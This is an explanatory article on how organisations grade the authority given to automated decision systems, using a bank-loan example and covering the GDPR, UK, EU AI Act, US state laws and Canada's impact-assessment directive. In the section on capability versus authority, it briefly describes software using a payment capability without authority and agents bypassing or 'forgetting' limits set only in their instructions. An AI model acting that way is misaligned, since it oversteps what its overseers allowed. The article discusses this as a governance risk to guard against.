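# Delegating High-Stakes Decisions to Automated Systems by Degrees

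## What it means to give a machine authority to decide

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim or invite an applicant to an interview. Some organisations use such software only for advice. Others let its output take effect before any employee has looked at the case, so that a claim is paid or an applicant is refused automatically. Several arrangements lie between these two, and an organisation can choose a different one for each kind of decision and change its choice later.

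A customer asks a bank for a $15,000 loan. The bank's software reads the customer's statements and credit history, estimates a 3% chance of default, and returns the answer "lend". The bank can handle that answer in four ways.

1. The software advises. A loan officer reads the estimate and the recommendation along with the file, and decides.
2. The software decides subject to approval. It sets the amount and the interest rate and prepares the contract, which an officer must confirm before the bank sends it.
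3. The software decides unless a person intervenes. The bank will pay out at noon the next day, and an officer can stop the payment until then.
4. The software decides and an auditor checks later. The bank pays out within seconds. The auditor examines a sample of the month's loans and can have the rules changed, but the customer already has the money.

The software, the data and the estimate are the same every time, and only the authority level, meaning how far the system may go on its own, differs. The largest step is from approval to intervention, because it changes what happens when nobody acts. A loan officer who is too busy to review applications holds up good loans if the bank requires approval, but lets bad ones through if the bank only allows intervention.

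### Capability, autonomy, authority and accountability

People who discuss automated decisions often confuse four properties. Capability is how well a system performs the task. For the lending software, it is how closely the software's estimates match the share of borrowers who later default. Autonomy is how much the system does without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something developers choose when they design an AI agent (software that takes actions in pursuit of a goal), separately from how capable the agent is. Decision authority is the right to make a decision take effect. Accountability is the duty to answer for the decision afterwards.

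A system can have very different amounts of autonomy, capability and decision authority. A lending program might work unattended overnight, collecting statements, asking customers for missing payslips and writing up each case, then leave every file for an officer to decide. It has a great deal of autonomy but no decision authority. A one-line rule that refuses every applicant under 18 has full authority over those cases but almost no capability.

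Current guidance draws similar lines in different words. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy separately from permission to act. A system may have permission to take part in an action and still have to stop for approval before the action goes ahead. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. IMDA also calls action-space "authority" or "capabilities", which is unfortunate because authority and capability can differ. A program may be connected to a bank's payment system while bank policy forbids it to pay anyone without an officer's consent. If it pays anyway, it has used a capability without authority. IMDA lists such unauthorised actions among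 the main risks of agents. For one open-source agent, it advises enforcing approval through the surrounding system where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its written instructions.

People remain accountable however much authority a system has. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) places accountability with the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy and use the system. It also warns that a human presence is not enough for control, because the person may lack the information to judge a case or the means to affect the part of the process that matters. A loan officer who sees only a score and a button is in that position, even if the bank's records show that a human made the decision.

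### Why a capable system may rightly hold little authority

The oil company ExxonMobil gives two AI systems less independence than its own staff judge them capable of. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates each system twice on five-step scales, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows. The permitted level cannot exceed the capability level. Within that limit, the company chooses a level based on the possible harm, whether staff could reverse the system's actions, and who would answer for a failure.

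One of the systems helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. It can query databases, interpret engineering drawings and run equipment-sizing calculations. Zheng and colleagues judge that it could carry out tasks under supervision, but ExxonMobil only lets it give advice. Staff have no independent record to check its answers against, a correct reading often depends on an engineer's tacit knowledge, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is installed down a well.

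The other system finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It has more authority because it makes repairs itself, though a supervisor approves the consequential ones. Staff can check its output against known data and reverse its repairs. The company still does not let it work unsupervised, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt data that other systems depend on. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates for either system, so the two cases show how a company might reason, but not whether the restraint prevented any losses.

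The same reasoning applies to the bank. Suppose its software predicts default better than its officers do, for both salaried customers and new businesses. The bank might still let the software decide only small loans to salaried customers and have it advise on loans to new businesses, because each of those loans is larger, its outcome takes years to appear and the bank cannot call the money back. A system also doesn't need much capability to hold authority over something narrow. Feng and colleagues point out that a fairly weak agent can work independently on simple, well-defined tasks.

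Withholding authority from a machine can also do harm. A needless wait for a signature harms the applicant, and an officer who overrides a sound recommendation makes the bank's lending worse. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention can degrade the result when the material is too complex for the person to follow. Sometimes there are too many cases for people to review each one. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) reports in the second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) that the ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Grab lets its software allocate trips without human review, partly because of the volume and partly because a poor allocation seldom endangers anyone. A loan refusal is more serious, so volume alone would not settle the question for a bank.

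### Levels of automation

The idea of grading automation by steps comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels. In the version that later writers usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts and then informs the person, either always (7), only on request (8) or only if it decides to (9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

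However, a single number describes a whole system badly, because most decisions involve several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For the loan, these are fetching the statements, estimating the chance of default, deciding whether to lend, and paying out. A bank could fully automate the fetching, the estimate and the payment, and leave only the choice to an officer.

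That bank would have given its software no authority to decide, but the software would still influence the result. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The officer who used to read two years of statements now reads a percentage and a summary, and may come to accept them with too little scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. Even a system that only gives advice should therefore be tested.

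The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gave an early rule for choosing a level of automation. It recommended a high degree of automated decision-making for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. For riskier tasks, it advised that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option, unless designers could guard against lost vigilance and fading skills. It also recommended that controllers carry out a suggested action themselves, by hand or by voice, because this would encourage them to review it. It rejected the availability of computer technology as a reason to automate.

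Other fields have since built scales of their own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from the undersea work to SAE J3016, the levels of driving automation that now anchor regulation and industry practice for cars, and then to the scale of Feng and colleagues, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published. The Knight Institute scale describes the role left to the user:

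- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or reaches a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

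The word "approver" could mislead anyone who uses this scale to write a policy on loans. The approver is at the fourth of five levels because the agent does most of its work without asking. An officer who confirms every loan is closer to the operator at level 1. The scale also covers only the user, who in a bank is the officer, and not the applicant, who has the most to lose from a wrong refusal.

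### In, on and over the loop

Regulators and company policies more often describe human involvement by a person's position relative to "the loop", the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information and acts. PDPC uses three terms. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts, as when a doctor chooses a diagnosis from a list that software has suggested. With a human over the loop, which PDPC also calls on the loop, a person monitors the system and can take control when something unexpected happens. With a human out of the loop, the system carries out its decisions and nobody can override them.

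Each position has a typical weakness. According to Methnani and colleagues, requiring human input at every step can create bottlenecks, and a supervisor on the loop must follow both the system and its surroundings closely enough to know when to step in. A supervisor who trusts the system too much will rarely intervene, and one who trusts it too little will interrupt work that was going well. Methnani and colleagues also think people can still oversee a system from out of the loop if they set the conditions under which it operates and decide how to evaluate it.

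Sources use these terms inconsistently. *Principles into Practice*, which deals with military uses of AI, separates "over the loop" from "on the loop" and uses "over the loop" for an operator with strategic oversight, who may have less information and less power to intervene. PDPC's example of a human over the loop is a driver whose satellite navigation system offers several routes. But the driver picks the route, which looks much like being in the loop. A policy that states what the person can do, by when, and what happens if the person does nothing will be clearer than one that relies on any of these labels.

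The table sets the four ways of handling the loan against the main scales. The matches are approximate.

| Handling of the loan | 1978 scale | Knight Institute role | ExxonMobil permitted level | Singapore's 2020 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software advises | 4 | Operator | 2 of 5 | In the loop |
| Decides subject to approval | 5 | Operator | 3 of 5 | In the loop |
| Decides unless a person intervenes | 6 | No direct match | 3 of 5, if staff can reverse or mitigate the action | Over (or on) the loop |
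| Decides, with later audit | 7 or 8 | Observer | 4 or 5 of 5 | Out of the loop |

### The older model of delegation, and where it fails

Organisations were dividing up authority long before they had computers. A purchasing manager may sign contracts up to a fixed sum but needs a director's signature for larger ones. A bank gives each loan officer a lending limit and sends larger or more unusual applications to a senior colleague or a credit committee. New employees serve a probation period, during which a supervisor checks more of their work and the employer can dismiss them more easily.

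Much of how employers delegate authority to people carries over to software. A loan officer with a $50,000 limit may be able to assess a $500,000 loan but isn't allowed to approve it. Zheng and colleagues draw on this distinction between ability and permission in their scheme. The software equivalent of the officer's limit is a cap, which fixes what the system may decide alone. A case above the cap becomes a referral and passes to a person. Authority can shrink as well as grow. An employer can lower an officer's limit after a bad year, and ExxonMobil's scheme likewise lets the company move a system from supervised action back to advice without reassessing its capability.

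The comparison fails because software repeats the same mistake many more times. Suppose a loan officer misreads seasonal workers' payslips and so wrongly refuses one applicant in twenty. An officer who handles ten files a day makes one wrong refusal every two days, and other officers probably read the payslips correctly. Software with the same flaw that handles 4,000 files a day wrongly refuses 200 seasonal workers daily, and no other officers are there to decide some of the cases correctly. A lending limit does little to contain this. A cap of $5,000 a loan keeps each mistake small, but 1,000 bad loans under that cap can still put $5 million at risk.

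Speed makes repetition worse. IMDA notes that agents can act too fast for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it causes harm, and that an early error can grow as later steps build on it. For instance, an invented inventory figure can lead to orders for far too much or too little. But software is easier to correct. Once the bank finds the payslip error, a single correction fixes every future case, whereas fifty officers would each need retraining.

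Probation also suits software poorly, because it assumes that an employee who passes will stay much the same afterward. A software supplier can replace the underlying model overnight, and a bank can connect a new source of data or rewrite the system's instructions. The earlier track record then describes a somewhat different system. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one operating environment. A new tool or setting could invalidate it, and the developer would have to apply for renewal, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. However, it is hard to know in advance which updates are minor. IMDA recommends formal procedures for managing changes because a small change can have an outsized effect, especially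 in a complex system.

Liability also encourages people to take care in situations that no written limit covers. A loan officer who lends recklessly can lose a bonus, a job or a professional licence, but nobody can discipline or sue a program. Methnani and colleagues describe a wider concern among scholars about an "accountability gap", in which existing law and ethics do not make clear who should answer for an autonomous system's actions. The organisation itself therefore has to decide who will answer for the system before granting it authority.

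Who must answer for a failure depends on how much authority the system has. According to Zheng and colleagues, an advisory system fails by giving bad advice, which a person can still catch. When people stop supervising individual steps, failures come more often from the system's design and the goals people gave it, and at the highest level from the policies and governance behind it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no system should operate above the level of accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept. If the bank's software pays out $15,000 within seconds on a loan that should never have gone through, no officer has seen the file, and the manager who decided that no officer needed to see it must answer for the loan.

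## What the law reserves for people

The law already limits that manager's choice. In the EU, the UK and some American states, an organisation may let software take certain decisions about people only if it meets conditions, and a few decisions legally require a person. Anyone setting authority levels should therefore start by marking which of the organisation's decisions these rules cover. A lender in the EU might find that it can freely automate sorting its post, but can automate refusing personal loans only with safeguards. It might also find that its software may not use health data to refuse anyone without that person's explicit consent.

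The laws differ mainly in what triggers them. Some apply only if no person plays a real part in the decision. Others apply if software has enough influence on the result, or if the organisation uses the software for a listed purpose. The difference matters most when software produces a score and a clerk clicks to confirm it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The right belongs to individuals, so it does not cover a decision about a loan to a limited company.

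Although the wording gives people a right, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition. Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, an organisation can infringe Article 22 even if the person affected never invokes it. The prohibition has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
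- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide for the same rights. Software may decide on the basis of sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

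The contract exception is the most useful one for lenders, but its requirement that the automated decision be "necessary" is strict. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the exception does not apply if a less intrusive method would work as well. A bank that receives 4,000 applications a day can argue that it has no such method, but one that receives 40 would struggle to, because its officers could read them all. Consent is often an even weaker basis, since a customer who can get a loan only by agreeing has not agreed freely.

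Under the same guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the software's output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. So if the bank's software only advises, or needs an officer's approval, its loans stay outside Article 22 only as long as the officer really decides. If the bank pays out unless somebody intervenes, most loans take effect without anyone having looked at them. It would be hard to argue that those decisions aren't solely automated, even if the bank audits them later.

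### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about consumers' creditworthiness. It compares a person with others who have similar characteristics and calculates a score, such as the probability that the person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

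If the CJEU had accepted that last argument, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had only supplied a number, and the lender could not have given one because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the calculation of the score as a decision in its own right, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

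A scoring company in SCHUFA's position therefore needs its own exception. A provision of German law regulated the use of scores, but the referring court seriously doubted that it was enough, because it did not cover how companies produce them.

The CJEU did not put a number on "strongly". A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German constitutional law site, remarks that it is not obvious that a score can be a decision, and that the CJEU settled the point by adopting the referring court's description. A lender that refuses 98% of low scorers is clearly covered, but one that refuses 60% may not be. Any lender can find its own figure by counting how many applicants below the cut-off its officers accept. If they accept almost nobody, the score determines the outcome, even if the lender's procedures give the decision to an officer. A very accurate score would produce the same pattern, but accuracy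 is no defence because the test concerns the score's influence.

The ruling is less clear about a bank that calculates its own scores. The CJEU was worried about a gap in legal protection when one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan, which doesn't arise when a bank does both. For that bank, the main question is whether the loan officer has a real part in the decision.

### The explanation owed

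In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court that later referred the case to the CJEU said the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

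An expert appointed by that court thought the agency should hand over the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives the customer a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard, because most people could not use them. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a bank might write that it would have granted the loan if the applicant's existing debts had been €2,000 lower.

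The CJEU ties the explanation to the right to contest the decision, because people who don't know why a company refused them cannot say what it got wrong. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

This ruling limits what an organisation can delegate, in addition to requiring disclosure. The CJEU held that the complexity of a system does not excuse its user from explaining it. If a bank can't find out which of an applicant's data led a system to refuse them, it should not let that system refuse anyone. The bank also can't meet its duty to explain by writing a plausible account afterwards if the software reached its result some other way.

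### Proposals to amend Article 22

Article 22 still has its original wording. The European Commission proposed to loosen it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states have also resisted that change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, keeps the prohibition and clarifies only the contract exception. Under the draft text in the Council's June *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the organisation would have to choose a less intrusive one.

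That clarification would let the bank with 40 applications a day rely on the contract exception, along with many other businesses that decide whether to accept a customer. Each person would still have the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that Parliament still had no position four days later. Talks between the institutions cannot begin until it has one, so an organisation setting limits for 2027 should plan around the existing text.

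### The looser rule in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed its own version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions.

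A British lender can now rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data when it makes an automated refusal. It no longer has to show that the refusal is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by consent. But it must inform people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Automated decisions that use sensitive data are still restricted under the old approach.

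The UK rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply to a decision with significant effects if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on that phrase on 31 March 2026, including *What is ADM?* (2026). According to a legal commentary published by Chambers, the test is whether someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority to change the outcome, is actively and genuinely involved.

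Each part of that test excludes a common arrangement. An auditor who samples last month's loans comes too late to influence them. A junior clerk who must confirm the score or ask a manager lacks authority. An officer who could have stopped a payment but never opened the file was not active.

Organisations also need to apply the test to each outcome separately. Edwin Coe, a London law firm, calls software that screens and ranks CVs a textbook example of automated decision-making. A recruiter may read every shortlisted CV carefully but have no part in rejecting the applicants the software had already filtered out.

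The ICO's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The test for meaningful involvement may also change. Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026 and a statutory code of practice after that. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful".

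### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, deciding on dismissals and helping judges to apply the law. A system that does not materially influence decisions can be exempt from the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. Credit-scoring software does profile people, so a bank's software stays in the category even if an employee reviews its scores.

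The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the political compromise of May 2026, which set a later date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 sets out the duties on human oversight. The provider (the company that develops the system) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and should be stricter for riskier or more autonomous systems. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to take. For example, the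 provider of a lending system might build a screen that shows the main reasons beside each score and instruct the bank to limit how many files an officer handles in a day.

The provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. A loan officer might need to know that it often misreads seasonal workers' payslips.
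2. Remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations for people to act on.
3. Interpret the output correctly. An estimated 3% chance of default means that about three in a hundred similar borrowers will default, and an officer who takes it as a mark out of a hundred will misjudge the case.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
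5. Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For a lender, this could mean that payments stop and new applications wait for an officer.

Article 14 adds a stronger duty for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

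That is the only case in which Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results. Its other requirements concern what overseers are able to do, and a bank could meet them with a supervisor who watches the system as a whole. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct). An officer can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it when busy.

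Other articles fill some of the gaps. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support for it. Article 86 lets people who are significantly affected by a decision ask the deployer what role the system played, even if an employee made the final decision. The GDPR also applies, so a bank that satisfies Article 14 may still need an exception under GDPR Article 22.

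### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's 2024 AI law. The new law covers systems that materially influence consequential decisions, such as those on lending or employment. An organisation must tell people that it uses such a system. After an adverse decision, it must explain the system's part in the decision, let the person correct wrong data and offer a qualified right to human reconsideration.

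California's privacy agency issued the state's rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses must comply with them from the same date. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They do not apply if a person is involved in the decision, and they define involvement more exactly than European law does. The person must know how to interpret the output, must review it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision.

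Businesses covered by the California rules must give notice before they use the technology, explain its use on request and let people opt out. They can often refuse the opt-out if they let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules will apply to banks less often than to employers or landlords, because California's privacy law exempts personal data already covered by a federal financial privacy act. Under older credit law, though, US lenders must tell applicants why they were refused.

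### One clerk under five laws

Suppose a clerk receives 400 applications a day, each with a score and a recommendation, and confirms every recommendation. In an eight-hour day, the clerk has an average of 72 seconds for each application.

| Law | Trigger | Does it cover the clerk's cases? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No real human part in a significant decision | Yes, because the clerk's part is a token one | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
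| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Yes | Allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | A listed high-risk use | Yes, whatever the clerk does | The bank must assign a competent overseer with real authority |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | The system materially influences the decision | Yes | Notice, explanation, correction and qualified human review |
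| California, from 1 January 2027 | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, unless the data are exempt | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal |

All five laws can apply to this clerk's decisions, so the bank gains little legally from the 72 seconds. If the bank instead hires an experienced officer who reads 30 files a day, considers evidence the software did not have and sometimes overrules it, Article 22, the UK rules and the California rules no longer apply to the officer's decisions. The AI Act still applies because the use has not changed, and Colorado's law probably does because the score still influences the result. If the score comes from an outside agency and the officer rarely departs from it, Article 22 may also still apply to the agency under the SCHUFA ruling.

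A law that applies only when no person takes part gives organisations a reason to add one. Ideally that person would be the experienced officer, but the clerk is cheaper to hire and can look the same from outside. Regulators can tell them apart only with evidence about how long reviewers spend on each case, what they see and how often they change the result. Laws that apply whenever an automated system is used in a decision or influences it avoid this problem, but they impose duties even where an officer decides with great care. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions instead scales human involvement to the assessed impact of the decision.

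### Mandatory review, or notice and appeal

Lawmakers can require a person to take part before a decision takes effect, or let software decide and give the people affected notice and an appeal. Article 22 is closer to the first approach, while the UK and Colorado are closer to the second.

One argument for requiring human involvement is that it protects people who never appeal, whether because they don't understand the notice, can't spare the time, or assume the computer must be right. A prohibition protects them because nobody has to invoke it. Mandatory review also happens before the harm. A driver wrongly dismissed by a delivery platform may miss a month's rent while waiting for an appeal, which helps explain why the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make such decisions.

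The argument for notice and appeal is that they direct human attention to the cases where somebody has a reason to think the software is wrong, and let the applicant supply facts that were never in the file. A reviewer who must approve everything has neither advantage and soon, like the clerk with 72 seconds, has too little time to examine each case.

At a hypothetical bank, software handles 4,000 loan applications a day and refuses 1,000 of them, 200 wrongly. The bank has 4,000 minutes a day for human review. If people must check every case, each gets one minute. If they review only appeals, and 5% of refused applicants appeal, each of the 50 cases gets 80 minutes.

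Appeals get far better reviews, but only ten of the 200 wrongly refused applicants are likely to appeal. If reviewers correct eight of those ten, 192 people remain wrongly refused. A hurried clerk who catches one wrong refusal in twenty would correct ten, two more than the appeals would. However, if the wrong refusals are the software's only errors, the clerk also sees 3,800 correct outputs, and overturning even 1% of them would add 38 mistakes.

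The comparison changes if people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal than the rest. If 30% of them appealed, with the same success rate, appeals would correct 48 errors. How well appeals compare with mandatory review therefore depends on how many wrongly refused people appeal, how many errors mandatory reviewers catch, and how many correct decisions those reviewers wrongly change. An organisation can measure all of these for its own decisions, and should do so before it relies on either safeguard.

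People also need to know that a decision has gone against them before they can appeal it. A borrower who is refused a loan knows, but a customer offered a lower credit limit by software may assume it is the standard one, and would have no reason to appeal unless the bank said that software had set it.

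## Sorting decisions by risk and setting limits

Within these legal bounds, an organisation still has to choose how much authority to give its software. It can't set one level for all its lending, because small loans to salaried customers and large loans to new businesses need different treatment. It needs to group decisions that are similar in kind, stakes and consequences of error into decision classes, and give each class its own authority level.

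Five properties of a class matter most:

- severity, meaning how much harm a wrong decision does
- reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo the decision and at what cost
- the number of people one fault would affect before somebody stopped it
- speed of detection, meaning how soon an error comes to light
- feasibility of review, meaning whether a person has the time and information to judge each case before it takes effect

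A bank might sort four of its decisions like this:

| Decision class | Harm from an error | Can the bank undo it? | Cases one fault could reach | When an error shows | Can officers review every case? | Authority level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a missing payslip | Slight | Yes | Thousands a day | Within days | No, and they needn't | Decides, with later audit |
| Lending up to $5,000 to a salaried customer | Moderate | Not once it has paid | Hundreds a day | After months | No | Decides, with later audit and a cap on the total |
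| Refusing a personal loan | Can be severe for the applicant | Only if somebody notices | Hundreds a day | Perhaps never | Yes, with enough staff | Decides subject to approval |
| Lending $200,000 to a new business | Severe | No | A few a week | After years | Yes | Advises |

Approvals and refusals are in separate classes because mistaken approvals are easier to detect. A bad loan eventually leads to missed payments, but nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Canada's immigration department also separates them. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine systems that automatically decide some part of an immigration application, and every automatic decision it describes is an approval. In seven of them, an officer makes the final decision. The other two, which handle electronic travel authorisations and emergency travel from Ukraine,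 can give final approval and use only rules that officers wrote. The systems that also use statistical analysis always pass the case to an officer.

Reversibility depends on the setting. As Zheng and colleagues point out, staff can undo a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled codebase, but not the commands an agent has sent to a chemical plant. ExxonMobil's procedure calls for redesigning an application before using it if the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, where people keep full control and use the system only for single tasks.

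### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government sorts its automated systems with a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and covers most federal departments, though not the tax agency. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies both to software that decides cases and to software that only scores, sorts or summarises them for an officer. It does not apply to software that carries out a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age.

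Departments answer the questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they start designing a system, and again before they put it into use. They must publish the final results. The 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact on people and the environment, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures to reduce the risk, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

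The score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels. The 2023 text of the directive attaches these requirements to them:

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision | Outside experts to consult | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software | None | Nobody specified |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Software | At least one | Nobody specified |
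| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | At least one | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | At least two | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Levels III and IV, people must also take part at specific points before the final decision. Staff training increases with the level, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, where the department must be able to verify that staff have completed them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the directive can extend to AI agents.

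The 2023 text of the directive does not require human involvement in individual decisions at the two lower levels. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that people should be able to override the software at every level, and that departments should record those overrides and use them to find faults. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* says the amendments strengthened senior accountability, testing and monitoring.

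Low-risk systems face few requirements. For example, a system that helps officials prioritise employment insurance files scored 30 points, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That score put it in Level I, so it required neither peer review nor notice to claimants.

Adding up points can hide a severe risk in one area behind low scores in others, though. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. A real system would also score some points for its data and design, but under this scoring, software could still make final decisions of a kind where errors are irreversible.

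The 15% deduction can have a similar effect. Suppose a system scores 95 points, or 56%, and falls in Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the system's score drops to about 81 points, or 48%, and it moves to Level II. A person then no longer has to make the final decision, even though the software may be no more accurate than before.

The tool's instructions also require staff who don't know an answer to choose the lowest-scoring option. That is cautious for a question about safeguards, but for a question about risk it makes a system look safer the less its owners know about it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) observes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. Here, departments assess their own systems, and a system wrongly placed at Level I also avoids the expert review that might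 have exposed the mistake. An organisation that borrows the questionnaire could fix much of this by giving unknown risks the highest score and letting a single answer, such as "irreversible", set a minimum level whatever the total.

### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA's framework for AI agents (version 1.5, published in May 2026) lists factors that affect risk but has no scores or thresholds. It leaves the organisation to weigh the factors.

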